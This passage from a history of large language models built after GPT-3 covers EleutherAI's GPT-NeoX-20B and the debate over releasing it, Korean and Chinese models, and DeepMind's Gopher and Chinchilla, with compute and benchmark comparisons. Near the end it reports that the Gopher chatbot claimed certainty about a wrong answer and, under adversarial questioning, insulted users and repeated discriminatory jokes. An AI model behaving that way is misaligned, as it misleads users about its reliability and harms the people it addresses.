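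CoreWeave, which was starting a cloud business for AI, also benefited from the project. EleutherAI gave its new cluster a demanding test, and the volunteers spent two weeks getting the network between the servers to work properly. CoreWeave also got to sell the finished model first. On 2 February 2022, the model appeared on GooseAI, a paid service that CoreWeave ran with Anlatan, the company behind the story-writing app NovelAI. The public had to wait another week to download the weights, a delay that EleutherAI (2022) described as a thank-you to its donors. CoreWeave (2022) advertised the model as the largest publicly available language model and pointed out that it had been trained on CoreWeave's cluster.

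Publishing the weights also suited CoreWeave, which rented out hardware. The cheapest way to run the model was on two top-end gaming cards or one professional GPU, and fine-tuning it took much more hardware, so many people who downloaded it would need to rent.

### Training the 20-billion-parameter model

In 2021 the group had code that it believed could train a 175-billion-parameter model, but a worldwide chip shortage delayed the hardware. When CoreWeave's cluster was ready that autumn, the volunteers instead trained GPT-NeoX-20B, a 20-billion-parameter model with a design based on GPT-3's.

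The volunteers had to choose a learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. A rate that is too high can make training unstable, and one that is too low wastes computation because the model learns slowly. Developers can find a good rate by trying several, but this was impractical for the volunteers with a model this large. Brown and colleagues had published rates of 0.0001 for their 13-billion-parameter model and 0.00006 for GPT-3, and Black and colleagues interpolated between the two to get 0.000097. (The text of their paper misprints this as a number ten times smaller, but the table of settings gives the correct value.) They also copied GPT-3's batch size, about 3.15 million tokens per step. They later wrote that their settings were almost certainly not the best, since their model and data differed from OpenAI's.

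The cluster had 96 A100 chips, eight in each of twelve servers. At two bytes per parameter, the model's weights alone would have filled one chip's 40 gigabytes of memory. Training takes several times more memory, partly because the software also stores running averages of past adjustments to every parameter. The team therefore split each copy of the model across the eight chips in a server. It divided the model's 44 layers into four consecutive groups and gave each group to a pair of chips, which shared the arithmetic within every layer.

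Each of the twelve servers held a copy of the model. In each step, the copies processed different passages of text, and the servers combined the results so that every copy made the same adjustment. This kept most of the traffic inside the servers, where chips could exchange data faster than between servers. Using software built on Megatron and DeepSpeed, the team got each chip to perform 117 trillion operations a second, about 38 per cent of its theoretical maximum.

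One mistake came to light too late to fix. Each layer of the model has an attention part, which relates tokens to one another, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. GPT-3 runs one after the other. EleutherAI ran them side by side and added the results, a trick that had sped up its earlier training code by 15 per cent. Both parts were supposed to share a layer normalisation (LN), a step that rescales the numbers coming in:

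x + Attention(LN₁(x)) + FeedForward(LN₁(x))

Because of an oversight in the code, each part got its own:

x + Attention(LN₁(x)) + FeedForward(LN₂(x))

Restarting would have thrown away too much work. Later experiments with small models suggested that the error made no difference to performance.

Storage caused more trouble. The volunteers wanted to keep snapshots of the model throughout training but had not set aside enough space. Someone had to move the old files by hand, and EleutherAI admits in its account of the period that more than once everyone forgot and the run crashed.

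EleutherAI planned to stop training after one pass through the Pile, or about 300 billion tokens. The model was still improving, so the team began a second pass and stopped in late January 2022. EleutherAI's account gives the total as 400 billion tokens, but the paper's figures of 150,000 steps and 3.15 million tokens per step imply about 472 billion. The higher total is about 24 tokens per parameter, compared with fewer than two for GPT-3. Two months later, DeepMind published evidence that developers had been training large models on far too little text for their size, and recommended a ratio close to the one EleutherAI had reached by accident.

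Training GPT-NeoX-20B took 1,830 hours, or 76 days, and testing and other work used the equivalent of another 920 hours. Counting six operations per parameter per token gives about 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP, 18 per cent of GPT-3's total. Multiplying the training time by the speed of the chips gives a higher figure, 7.4 × 10^22, probably because a memory-saving setting made the chips repeat some calculations. The estimate in Cottier's post is 9.3 × 10^22, a little under a third of GPT-3's compute, though the post mistakenly calls it roughly three times as much. All three estimates are below 10^23 FLOP, so GPT-NeoX-20B was not a GPT-3-class model.

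### Scores against GPT-3

Black and colleagues compared their model with the versions of GPT-3 in OpenAI's API. They could not afford to run GPT-3 with examples in the prompt, so these percentage scores are for prompts without examples.

| Test | GPT-J (6 billion) | GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | Curie (about 6.7 billion) | Davinci (about 175 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 68.3 | 72.0 | 69.3 | 75.2 |
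| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 17.0 | 25.9 | 19.6 | 40.9 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 34.0 | 38.0 | 33.4 | 43.5 |
| Two-digit addition | 23.8 | 57.0 | 2.5 | 76.9 |
| Two-digit subtraction | 21.6 | 68.0 | 7.6 | 58.0 |
| Three-digit addition | 8.8 | 9.9 | 0.3 | 34.2 |

Davinci did better than GPT-NeoX-20B on 14 of the 16 language tests for which the paper gives both scores. Averaged over all 16, GPT-NeoX-20B scored 48.1 per cent, Davinci 51.9 and Curie 46.8, which put the new model only about a quarter of the way from Curie to Davinci. It was furthest behind Davinci on general knowledge, which a model with fewer parameters has less room to store.

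It was surprisingly good at arithmetic, and even beat Davinci at two-digit subtraction. Black and colleagues attribute this to the amount of mathematics in the Pile, but warn that the results may not reflect better reasoning. Other researchers had found that GPT-J was more accurate on arithmetic problems whose numbers appeared more often in its training data.

The volunteers also learned that test results can easily mislead. Their first announcement understated the model's performance because of a bug in the code that joined its pieces after training. On one multiple-choice test, they found that comparing the probabilities a model assigned to the full text of each answer, rather than to the letters A to D, could raise scores by about as much as moving from a 6.7-billion-parameter model to a 175-billion-parameter one. Claims that one model matches another mean little unless the developer tested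 both in the same way.

### The argument over release

OpenAI had kept GPT-3's weights private partly to prevent misuse. EleutherAI's leaders also took the dangers of AI seriously, but thought publishing weights would make people safer. They explained why in 2021, before they had a 20-billion-parameter model to release.

EleutherAI's first argument was that some safety research is impossible without the weights. Interpretability researchers study the calculations a model uses to reach its answer, but an API gives them only the model's output. They need large models because some abilities, such as learning from examples in the prompt, barely appear in small ones. GPT-3 had been in use for a year without disaster, so the group considered models of that size safe enough to study and wanted researchers to start before anyone built a dangerous one.

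Their second argument was that secrecy had already failed. EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model* attributes more than 99 per cent of the damage from GPT-3 to the publication of the paper, which showed everyone that simply making a model bigger would work. Governments and large companies could now build their own. The group expected the most dangerous 1 per cent of users to do nearly all the harm, and thought they would get the technology anyway. It compared language models to Photoshop, and said society should learn to deal with fake text as it had with fake pictures. Black and colleagues added that companies opposed to release were proposing to keep their own models while preventing other people from having them.

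Black and colleagues had some evidence for the first argument, since several studies had depended on earlier public models, including work on how models memorise their training data and where they store facts. But they had also promised snapshots from the training run to anyone who asked, and by the end of 2022 they had received no serious requests. By contrast, two papers cited EleutherAI's Pythia within a week of its release in December 2022. Pythia was a set of smaller models designed for studying how models change during training.

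The argument about secrecy was weaker. EleutherAI wrote that if volunteers with donated chips could build a GPT-3, almost anyone could, but the volunteers never built one. The argument holds for governments and large companies, which can afford to train their own models, but not for small-time spammers or fraudsters, who can't and for whom a free download makes a real difference. EleutherAI could reply that such people do relatively little damage, but it gave no data to support its claim about the top 1 per cent.

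Another objection was that EleutherAI's work could speed up AI development. Hobbhahn and Räuker, in *How harmful are improvements in AI*, discuss the risk that people working on safety will accidentally speed up AI. In the comments, a defender of EleutherAI said that its models were too far behind the best ones to contribute much to progress. The response was that if a model helps researchers who care about safety, it can also help those who don't. Black and colleagues defended EleutherAI in more detail. They argued that the laboratories pushing hardest to advance AI had better models of their own, and that OpenAI had already revealed the most valuable fact, which was that scaling worked.

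This is a good answer for the leading laboratories, but a weaker one for the companies just behind them, which had more to gain from free materials. AI21 trained Jurassic-1 on the Pile six months before GPT-NeoX-20B came out, so EleutherAI helped a commercial developer reach GPT-3's level before releasing a model close to that level itself. Releasing the data may have sped up competition more than releasing any of the weights did.

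EleutherAI said that it would not release a model of truly unprecedented size, such as one with a quadrillion parameters, because nobody could know what it might do.

### Why it stopped at 20 billion

Cottier counts EleutherAI's project as a failed attempt to replicate GPT-3, and blames a lack of chips, caused by both CoreWeave's limited budget and the worldwide shortage. Black, who did the largest share of the work on the model, told Cottier there was a 40 to 50 per cent chance that the team had the skills to replicate GPT-3 and lacked only the computing power. Cottier thought this was probably overconfident, because the team had never faced the problems that come up at full scale, but still estimated a more than 20 per cent chance that it would have succeeded by February 2022 with enough chips.

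A former participant who writes as cfoster0 disputed this account in a reply to Cottier on the online forum LessWrong, saying that many members did not want to push the frontier of what AI could do. On this view, the group's failure to build a larger model was partly a choice.

That fits the group's promise not to release an unprecedented model, and Leahy has said that EleutherAI would not publish anything that advanced the state of the art. But a copy of GPT-3 would not have advanced it in early 2022, because GPT-3 was almost two years old and Black and colleagues ranked their model thirteenth in size among dense language models. Members who were wary of advancing the state of the art could have supported a replication, although some may have objected to letting anyone download such a capable model.

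Until early 2022, the shortage of chips better explains why EleutherAI had not reproduced GPT-3. The group made its deal with CoreWeave to train a model of that size, and in mid-2021 it was saying publicly that it had the code and was waiting for the hardware. The 96 chips that arrived were far too few. At the pace of the 20-billion-parameter run, GPT-3's training would have taken about 14 months on all of them.

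After the release, the group was also short of people. Leahy left to co-found Conjecture, an AI safety company, while Gao and Wang joined OpenAI. Those who remained did most of their research elsewhere, and for several months members wondered whether EleutherAI was finished. Volunteers were learning skills that companies would pay hundreds of thousands of dollars a year for. The group later said, as The Decoder reported, that most members could not sustain cutting-edge research on top of a forty-hour working week.

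EleutherAI also had less reason to try again by the second half of 2022, when Biderman began to reorganise it as a non-profit institute. GPT-NeoX-20B had been the largest freely downloadable language model when it came out in February, but by the end of the year it was tied for sixth place, and the largest was as big as GPT-3. EleutherAI had trained large models because researchers could not otherwise get them, and it now turned to studying how they worked.

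## Large models in Korea and China

English made up about 93 per cent of GPT-3's training data and Korean less than 0.02 per cent, according to *What Changes Can Large-scale Language Models Bring?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2021). Chinese developers had the further problem that OpenAI did not offer its API in China. *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* (Ding and Xiao, 2023), a study of 26 Chinese models, describes the anxiety this caused about missing out on a new technology. While EleutherAI was waiting for chips, large companies in Korea and China were training their own models.

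The table compares five of these models. The compute estimates count six operations per parameter per token.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Chips | Outside access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PanGu-α (Huawei, April 2021) | 207 billion | About 40 billion | 5 × 10^22 | 2,048 Huawei Ascend 910s | None to the largest version by January 2023 |
| HyperCLOVA (Naver, May 2021) | 82 billion | 150 billion, later 300 billion | 7 × 10^22, later 1.5 × 10^23 | 1,024 Nvidia A100s | Planned through Naver's own platform |
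| Yuan 1.0 (Inspur, October 2021) | 245 billion | 180 billion | 2.7 × 10^23 | 2,128 GPUs | API, by application |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan (Baidu, December 2021) | 260 billion | Unclear | Unclear | Nvidia V100s and Huawei Ascend 910s | Baidu's platform for its ERNIE models |
| GLM-130B (Tsinghua University and Zhipu, August 2022) | 130 billion | 400 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 | 768 Nvidia A100s | Gated download |

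### PanGu-α: more parameters than GPT-3, less training

Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, built PanGu-α with Peking University, the start-up Recurrent AI and Peng Cheng Laboratory, a state-backed institute in Shenzhen. Zeng, Ren and colleagues (2021) write in *PanGu-α* that they took on the project because GPT-3 was available only through OpenAI's API and worked mainly in English. No existing collection of Chinese text was big enough, so the team gathered 80 terabytes of raw text and cut it to 1.1 terabytes. They removed advertisements, duplicates, web pages that were less than 60 per cent Chinese, and any web page containing more than three of 724 "sensitive" words.

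With 207 billion parameters, PanGu-α was larger than GPT-3, but Ding and Xiao report that Huawei stopped training it after 40 billion tokens. The six-operations rule then gives:

6 × 207 billion × 40 billion ≈ 5 × 10^22 FLOP

PanGu-α used a sixth of GPT-3's training compute and half of what Cottier's threshold requires, so it was not a GPT-3-class model. It would have needed about 80 billion training tokens to reach the threshold.

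The number of tokens used to train PanGu-α is not quite certain. *Yuan 1.0* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) gives a compute figure for the model that implies about 42 billion, which agrees with Ding and Xiao. Huawei's table of training settings lists 260,000 steps, with the number 2,048 beside the first half and 1,024 beside the second. These numbers are more likely to be chip counts than passages per step, because Huawei used 2,048 chips in the first half of training and then moved half of them to other experiments. If they were passages per step, they would imply 409 billion tokens and more compute than GPT-3. Another Huawei table, which shows how often training went through each source of text, also points to a much higher total than 42 billion, but its figures contradict one another.

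Other evidence suggests that training was cut short. Zeng, Ren and colleagues say that the model was still improving when training ended and was "under-trained". They tested only the 2.6-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions on standard tasks with examples in the prompt. For the largest version, they reported how well it predicted text and showed samples of its poems, summaries and fiction. Five months later, Kim and colleagues still described the model's training as ongoing.

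Huawei said it was looking for a way to give researchers and companies access to the models, either by releasing them or through an API. It did publish the software it had written to split training across its chips. Anyone who adopted that software would also be adopting MindSpore, Huawei's alternative to American machine-learning software, which it was part of.

### HyperCLOVA and the Korean language

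Naver runs South Korea's leading search engine, along with popular blogging, news and question-and-answer services. These gave it a huge supply of Korean text, which no foreign competitor had. Its training data totaled 562 billion tokens, almost half from blogs, with small amounts of English and Japanese from Wikipedia.

GPT-3 handled Korean badly, in part because of how it divided text into tokens. It built tokens from bytes, the units in which computers store text. A Korean character takes three bytes, compared with one for an English letter, so GPT-3 could break a single character into meaningless fragments. Korean also attaches particles to nouns and endings to verbs. Naver's software separated these parts before dividing the text into tokens.

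To see how much this mattered, Kim and colleagues trained 1.3-billion-parameter models that divided text in different ways. On sorting news headlines by topic, the model using Naver's method scored 58.7 and the one using GPT-3's method scored 48.3. Naver's method also did better on reading comprehension, but slightly worse on translation from Korean into English. Even the 82-billion-parameter HyperCLOVA translated poorly into English, scoring 10 on a standard measure against 40 for a specialised translation model. Kim and colleagues suspect that it was trained on too little English.

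Naver otherwise stayed close to GPT-3's design. Training the 82-billion-parameter model on 150 billion tokens took 13.4 days and about 7.4 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below Cottier's threshold. Most of the published test results are for this version. Naver then trained the model on 300 billion tokens for use in its products, which doubled the compute and made HyperCLOVA a GPT-3-class model.

Naver planned to share the model through HyperCLOVA Studio, a website and API much like OpenAI's. Its own staff tried the service first. Designers who could not program used it to create chatbots with different personalities and to write titles for online sales events. Nine experts compared the sales titles with ones written by people. They preferred HyperCLOVA's 33 per cent of the time and the human ones 31 per cent, and rated the rest as ties. Kim and colleagues hoped to create "an ecosystem" of Korean products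 built on the studio. Naver's cloud division, which had supported the training, stood to benefit if they succeeded.

Naver also proposed to give users more than ordinary API access without releasing the weights. Normally only someone who holds the weights can run the backward pass, which calculates how to reduce a model's error. Naver would run it on its own servers for a customer's prompt and send back the result, which the customer could use to train a small program that improved the prompt. In a test on film reviews, training this way with 4,000 labelled examples raised the accuracy of a 13-billion-parameter model from 87.9 to 90.7 per cent.

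### Yuan 1.0 and a misleading comparison

Inspur, a Chinese server maker, described its model Yuan 1.0 in October 2021. Its engineers chose the model's shape to suit the machines they would train it on. Like AI21 Labs, they used fewer layers than GPT-3 (76) and a longer list of numbers for each token (16,384). This reduced the time that chips spent waiting for one another, and the cluster reached 45 per cent of its theoretical speed. They trained the model on 5 terabytes of Chinese text, filtered from more than 850 terabytes of web pages, books and other sources. Inspur had a list of 9,759 sensitive words and removed any article that contained even one word from the stricter part of the list.

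Wu and colleagues put Yuan 1.0's training compute at 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, compared with 3.1 × 10^23 for GPT-3. But they counted eight operations per parameter per token, rather than the six used for GPT-3, because their software repeated part of the calculation to save memory. On the same basis as GPT-3, Yuan 1.0 took 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP, about 15 per cent less than GPT-3 but still well above Cottier's threshold. Ding and Xiao cite the original comparison as evidence that Chinese models had overtaken GPT-3 in training compute.

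Inspur's comparison of training losses is even less meaningful. Wu and colleagues compared Yuan's loss of 1.64 with 1.73 for GPT-3 and 2.49 for PanGu-α. Loss depends on the text and on how a model divides it into tokens, so it cannot rank models trained on different languages with different vocabularies.

Yuan's results on Chinese tasks are better evidence of its quality. Wu and colleagues showed 83 people 24 texts by the model, including poems, news articles and dialogues, alongside human writing, much of it from well-known works. Participants correctly identified whether the model or a person had written a text 49 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. Yuan's articles did become repetitive when they were longer than 1,000 characters.

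As AI21 had found with Jurassic-1, the way researchers posed a question could change the score. Yuan tended to favour certain answers whatever the text said. Inspur's engineers corrected for this by dividing the probability of each answer by its probability when the text was missing:

P(answer given the text) ÷ P(answer given no text)

They also let several synonyms stand for each answer. Together, the two changes raised Yuan's accuracy at classifying product reviews as positive or negative from 54 to 87 per cent, without further training.

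### ERNIE 3.0 Titan

Baidu, which runs China's best-known search engine, trained ERNIE 3.0 Titan with Peng Cheng Laboratory. In *ERNIE 3.0 Titan*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2021) called it the largest dense Chinese model so far. It differed more from GPT-3 than the models from Huawei, Naver and Inspur did. Besides predicting text, it learned from a knowledge graph, a database that stores each fact as two things and the relation between them. During training, the model had to fill in either a hidden relation or hidden words in an encyclopedia sentence that matched the fact. It also learned to tell human writing from text generated by an earlier ERNIE model, so that it could rank its own drafts and discard the worst.

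ERNIE's results include a rare direct comparison with GPT-3 in Chinese. On a set of factual questions, GPT-3 got 14.8 per cent right and ERNIE 3.0 Titan got 22.8 per cent. Huawei's 13-billion-parameter PanGu-α was trained mostly on Chinese text, but it got only 13.9 per cent, slightly less than GPT-3, a much larger model trained mainly on English.

It is unclear whether ERNIE 3.0 Titan was a GPT-3-class model. Sun and colleagues say the model was still in training when they tested it. They describe the training collection as 4 terabytes of Chinese text, but that does not show how much of it the model had processed. The model would have passed the threshold after about 64 billion tokens. Ding and Xiao give two incompatible estimates of its training compute, 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP in a table and the equivalent of 3.1 × 10^23 in their text. The higher one mistakenly treats Baidu's calculation of the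 time needed to train a model like GPT-3, 28 days on 2,048 Nvidia V100 chips, as the time Baidu spent training Titan.

### Home-made chips and national pride

Baidu used its own Nvidia chips and Peng Cheng Laboratory's Huawei chips, and ran both with PaddlePaddle, its own machine-learning software. The Huawei chips were fast at large, regular calculations but slow at small or irregular ones, so the smaller parts of the model delayed the rest. After Baidu's engineers divided the work differently, training ran more than twice as fast with only 22 per cent more chips.

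Chinese companies had commercial reasons to train models on domestic products. Huawei sells chips and cloud computing, and training a model entirely on its own products showed customers what those products could do. Ding and Xiao found that Chinese developers also appealed to national feeling when they advertised their use of domestic hardware and software. But most Chinese developers still depended on Nvidia, an American supplier. Only three of the 26 models in Ding and Xiao's study came with an explicit statement that the developers had not used Nvidia's chips to train them.

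Restrictions on access to GPT-3 strengthened the case for independence. An expert at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed laboratory, warned that the restrictions could become a "technological blockade" if language models turned into a strategic resource. He compared developing large models to an arms race and said that the academy had a duty to release Chinese ones. Developers also competed for prestige by announcing that their models were larger than American ones or scored higher on tests.

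These statements show how developers justified their models in public, but not how much national pride influenced the decision to build them. The language gap and the chance to sell cloud services would have been enough reason for a large technology company, and Naver had both motives in South Korea.

### State-backed laboratories

The Chinese government had usually paid for research through grants from a national science foundation. Ding and Xiao describe a newer approach in which state-backed laboratories bring researchers, companies and computing together and often help to build the models themselves. They identify three such laboratories:

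- **Peng Cheng Laboratory** opened in Shenzhen in March 2018 with the backing of the provincial government. It took part in PanGu-α and supplied computing for ERNIE 3.0 Titan.
- **Zhejiang Lab** dates from September 2017. The Zhejiang provincial government, Zhejiang University and the technology company Alibaba set it up in Hangzhou.
- **The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence** is a non-profit institute founded in November 2018. The Ministry of Science and Technology and the city's government and Communist Party committee sponsor it. It draws on scholars from Tsinghua and Peking universities and on leaders from companies such as Baidu and ByteDance.

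Large models suited this arrangement because they needed more computing than an ordinary research grant would buy. The French state later helped BLOOM in a similar way, with a grant of computing time. The laboratories also contributed data. The Beijing academy released WuDaoCorpora, a collection with 2.3 terabytes of Chinese text and 300 gigabytes of English, and the developers of GLM-130B used about a terabyte of the Chinese text.

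In 2022 the academy published a 200-page survey of large models with nearly 100 authors, and then had to admit that parts of it were plagiarised. Ding and Xiao see the episode as a sign that the academy struggled to coordinate so many people and check their work.

State support was also not essential. Naver's paper on HyperCLOVA lists only company staff, and so does Inspur's on Yuan 1.0.

### Why Wu Dao 2.0 is not comparable

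In the summer of 2021 the Beijing academy announced Wu Dao 2.0, which it said had 1.75 trillion parameters. English-language news reports called it the largest language model ever, ten times the size of GPT-3.

The comparison was misleading because Wu Dao 2.0 was a sparse model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. It had a mixture-of-experts design, which combines many smaller networks called experts. According to Wu and colleagues, each expert in such models had at most about 10 billion parameters. They also knew of no such model that anyone had tested the way Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3, with a task described only in the prompt.

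Alibaba's M6-10T, another sparse model from 2021, shows that a high parameter count doesn't necessarily mean high training compute. It had 10 trillion parameters, 57 times as many as GPT-3, but Ding and Xiao put its training compute at 5.5 × 10^21 FLOP, less than 2 per cent of GPT-3's.

Wu Dao 2.0 was a family of models that included a language model, an image generator and a model that worked with both text and pictures. Its main language model came in two versions, a dense one with 11 billion parameters and a sparse one with 198 billion. No paper clearly describes the 1.75-trillion-parameter model, so outsiders cannot check what it could do or estimate its training compute.

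BaGuaLu, a later sparse project, allowed even higher parameter counts. Researchers from Tsinghua, the Beijing academy, Alibaba and Zhejiang Lab ran it on a Chinese supercomputer with Chinese-made processors. Ding and Xiao say in one place that the researchers trained a model with 174 trillion parameters, but their table gives 14.5 trillion for the model and 174 trillion as the most the system could handle.

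### GLM-130B

GLM-130B came from Tsinghua University, in Beijing, and Zhipu, a Chinese AI company where several of the student authors had interned. In *GLM-130B*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2022) set out to build an openly available model at least as good as GPT-3. The model was the only one of the five trained on equal amounts of Chinese and English, about 200 billion tokens of each. Much of the English came from EleutherAI's Pile.

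The team had access to 96 servers, each with eight A100 chips, for 60 days in the spring and summer of 2022. At six operations per parameter per token, training a model with 130 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens takes 3.12 × 10^23 FLOP, almost exactly the same as GPT-3. Ding and Xiao's much lower estimate of 4.6 × 10^22 seems to come from counting 96 chips instead of 96 servers.

Unlike GPT-3, which reads a passage from left to right, GLM-130B learned by filling in blanks, using all the visible text on both sides. It wrote the missing words one token at a time. In 70 per cent of the training passages, the blank ran to the end of the passage, which taught the model to continue a text as GPT-3 does.

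During training, the loss repeatedly jumped, and sometimes the model never recovered. Zeng, Liu and colleagues made more than 30 failed attempts at this scale and spent months looking for the cause. They found that a jump usually came a few steps after a surge in the adjustments to the embedding layer, the part of the model that turns each token into a list of numbers. Cutting those adjustments to a tenth of their size removed most of the jumps. The final run had only three, all late in training. The team published this remedy with its code and training logs so that other developers would not have to repeat the search.

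The finished model did slightly better than GPT-3 in English. When asked for the last word of a passage, it was right 80.2 per cent of the time, 5 points more than GPT-3. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, it was only 0.9 points ahead. Much of its lead on the first test came from reading in both directions, since a version that could only read from left to right did about as well as GPT-3.

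GLM-130B was also much easier to run. Its developers chose 130 billion parameters because a model of that size would fit on one server with eight 40-gigabyte chips. They then found they could store each parameter in half a byte instead of two bytes and lose almost no accuracy. This shrank the weights from 260 gigabytes to about 65, small enough to fit on four gaming cards with 24 gigabytes of memory each. EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B, with less than a sixth as many parameters, had needed two such cards.

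Developers had to apply for access to GLM-130B's weights, at least in January 2023, although its code was open to everyone. Sources disagree about access to the weights, but the best evidence comes from Ding and Xiao, who applied themselves. They describe a relatively stringent screening process, with a form that asked for an applicant's background and intended use. Zeng, Liu and colleagues call the weights "publicly accessible", while Cottier says in one place that anyone could download them and in another that applicants needed approval.

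Zhipu, now known outside China as Z.ai, released later GLM models with open weights. The US government restricted the company's access to American technology in January 2025, and Zhipu listed its shares in Hong Kong a year later.

### Access in China

In January 2023, Ding and Xiao found only four Chinese models or platforms they could use. Yuan 1.0 and GLM-130B required an application. The Beijing academy's Wu Dao platform and Baidu's Wenxin platform, which offered the company's ERNIE models, did not screen users in the same way. All four had user agreements that banned harmful content, much as OpenAI's did.

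Ding and Xiao think the screening was probably meant to prevent misuse. Chinese developers had written about that risk, contrary to a common belief abroad that they ignored it. Twelve of the 26 projects discussed ethics or governance. Wu and colleagues, for example, showed that Yuan 1.0 would generate arguments for or against women's equality depending on the opening sentence they gave it, and concluded that the use of such models needed regulation.

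China's first eight officially approved models, led by Baidu's Ernie Bot, opened to the public in August 2023, nine months after ChatGPT. MERICS's *Large language model development in China thrives, but geopolitics may spell trouble* attributes the delay to heavy regulation.

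## Gopher, PaLM and other models that stayed inside their laboratories

AI21 Labs, Inspur and Zhipu all let at least some outsiders use their models, but DeepMind and Google, two of the best-equipped AI laboratories in the world, let almost nobody use theirs. By December 2020, seven months after OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3, DeepMind had a larger and generally better model, which it didn't announce until a year later.

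### Gopher

DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, built Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters. According to *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021), DeepMind trained it on 300 billion tokens in November and December 2020, using 4,096 of Google's TPU chips for 920 hours. At six operations per parameter per token, this took about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, 1.6 times GPT-3's total. The text came from MassiveText, DeepMind's own 10.5-terabyte collection of web pages, books, news and code.

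Cottier is 90 per cent confident that Gopher was the first language model to outperform GPT-3. Geoffrey Irving, the last-named author of the Gopher paper, told Cottier that DeepMind began work on larger language models soon after he moved there from OpenAI in October 2019, before the GPT-3 paper came out, though GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". This is one participant's memory, but the timetable supports it. Gopher's training began about half a year after the GPT-3 paper, which would have left little time to assemble the text, software and chips if DeepMind had begun only then.

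Irving wanted large models for research on AI safety. In one proposal, called debate, two AI systems argue about a question while a person judges which has the better case. Debate can only work if the systems can follow and produce human arguments. Rae and colleagues call safety research a central motivation for building Gopher.

### How Gopher compared with GPT-3

Rae and colleagues compared Gopher with the best published score from any earlier language model, including GPT-3 and Jurassic-1. Gopher did better on 100 of the 124 tests for which they found such scores. Beating the best earlier model is harder than beating GPT-3 alone, but the count also favors Gopher. Gopher was far ahead of GPT-3 on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and the team counted each of MMLU's 57 subjects as a separate test.

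The table gives percentage scores on eight tests that researchers had also given to GPT-3. It includes Microsoft and Nvidia's Megatron-Turing NLG and DeepMind's next model, Chinchilla.

| Test | GPT-3 (175 billion) | Gopher (280 billion) | Megatron-Turing NLG (530 billion) | Chinchilla (70 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 43.9 | 60.0 | – | 67.6 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 60.5 | 79.3 | 78.2 | 83.7 |
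| HellaSwag (common sense) | 78.9 | 79.2 | 80.2 | 80.8 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 81.0 | 81.8 | 82.0 | 81.8 |
| Winogrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 70.2 | 70.1 | 73.0 | 74.9 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 76.2 | 74.5 | 76.6 | 77.4 |
| Natural Questions (factual knowledge) | 29.9 | 28.2 | – | 35.5 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 71.2 | 61.3 | – | 72.3 |

Gopher beat GPT-3 on four of these eight tests and lost on the other four. Its two big leads were on MMLU and BoolQ, and it was ten points behind on TriviaQA. Rae and colleagues also reported a lead of 71.6 per cent to 46.8 on a high-school reading exam, but DeepMind later warned that this comparison was invalid because the two teams had presented the questions differently. Gopher was probably the better model overall, though by less than the count of 100 out of 124 suggests.

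Adding parameters helped more in some subjects than in others. DeepMind had also trained five smaller models on the same text, and Gopher improved on the best of these by more than a quarter on 79 of 152 tests. Some of the largest gains were in medicine, science and the humanities, while those in mathematics and logic were much smaller.

### A year of silence

Before DeepMind announced Gopher, others judged the state of the field without knowing about its best model. When the forum post of August 2021 remarked on how little AI21 Labs had gone beyond GPT-3, Gopher was already eight months old. In September 2021, forecasters competing for prizes predicted that the best MMLU score would be 57.1 per cent in June 2022 and 63.4 per cent a year later. Gopher, which scored 60.0 per cent, had finished training nine months before these forecasts.

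When Rae and colleagues first described Gopher publicly, their paper gave plenty of practical detail, including the model's dimensions, learning rates and batch sizes, the proportions of its training text and an account of what had gone wrong. One mistake was storing each parameter in only two bytes to save memory, which leaves room for just a few significant digits. Late in training, adjustments were often too small to alter the rounded number, so many parameters stopped changing. To avoid this, Rae and colleagues recommended that "future groups" training large models keep a second, more precise copy of each parameter for the adjustments and round it only when running the model.

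DeepMind released neither Gopher's weights nor its training dataset, MassiveText. A summary of the model's intended uses names DeepMind's own researchers as the main users and states, "We will not make this model available publicly." It also says that nobody should build applications on the model without further work on safety and fairness.

Rae and colleagues at DeepMind turned Gopher into a chatbot by starting each conversation with a prompt that described a respectful, polite and inclusive assistant. The chatbot could discuss cell biology and supply a correct link to Wikipedia. It also named the wrong winner of the 2021 women's US Open and, when the user asked whether it was uncertain about its answers, said it was not. In a separate DeepMind study, researchers used Gopher to write hostile questions for the chatbot, which then insulted the user and repeated discriminatory jokes from its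 training data.

### Chinchilla: a smaller model with more to read

In March 2022 DeepMind described a model that outperformed Gopher at almost everything with a quarter of the parameters. The paper, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), examined how a developer should divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and a longer training run.

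The accepted advice on how to divide extra compute between model size and training text came from Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI. They recommended that a developer with ten times the compute make the model 5.5 times larger and increase the training text only 1.8 times. Most developers went further and did not increase the text at all. GPT-3, Jurassic-1 and Gopher differed greatly in number of parameters, but were all trained on about 300 billion tokens.

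Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. In one set of experiments, they trained models of several sizes at each of nine compute levels, giving the smaller ones more text so that every model at a given level used the same number of operations. The smallest models did badly because they had too few parameters, and the largest because they had seen too little text. The best size lay in between and grew steadily as compute increased. Two other methods, one of which fitted a formula to all the results, gave similar answers. Parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate, so a developer with ten times the compute should increase each by a factor of about 3.2.

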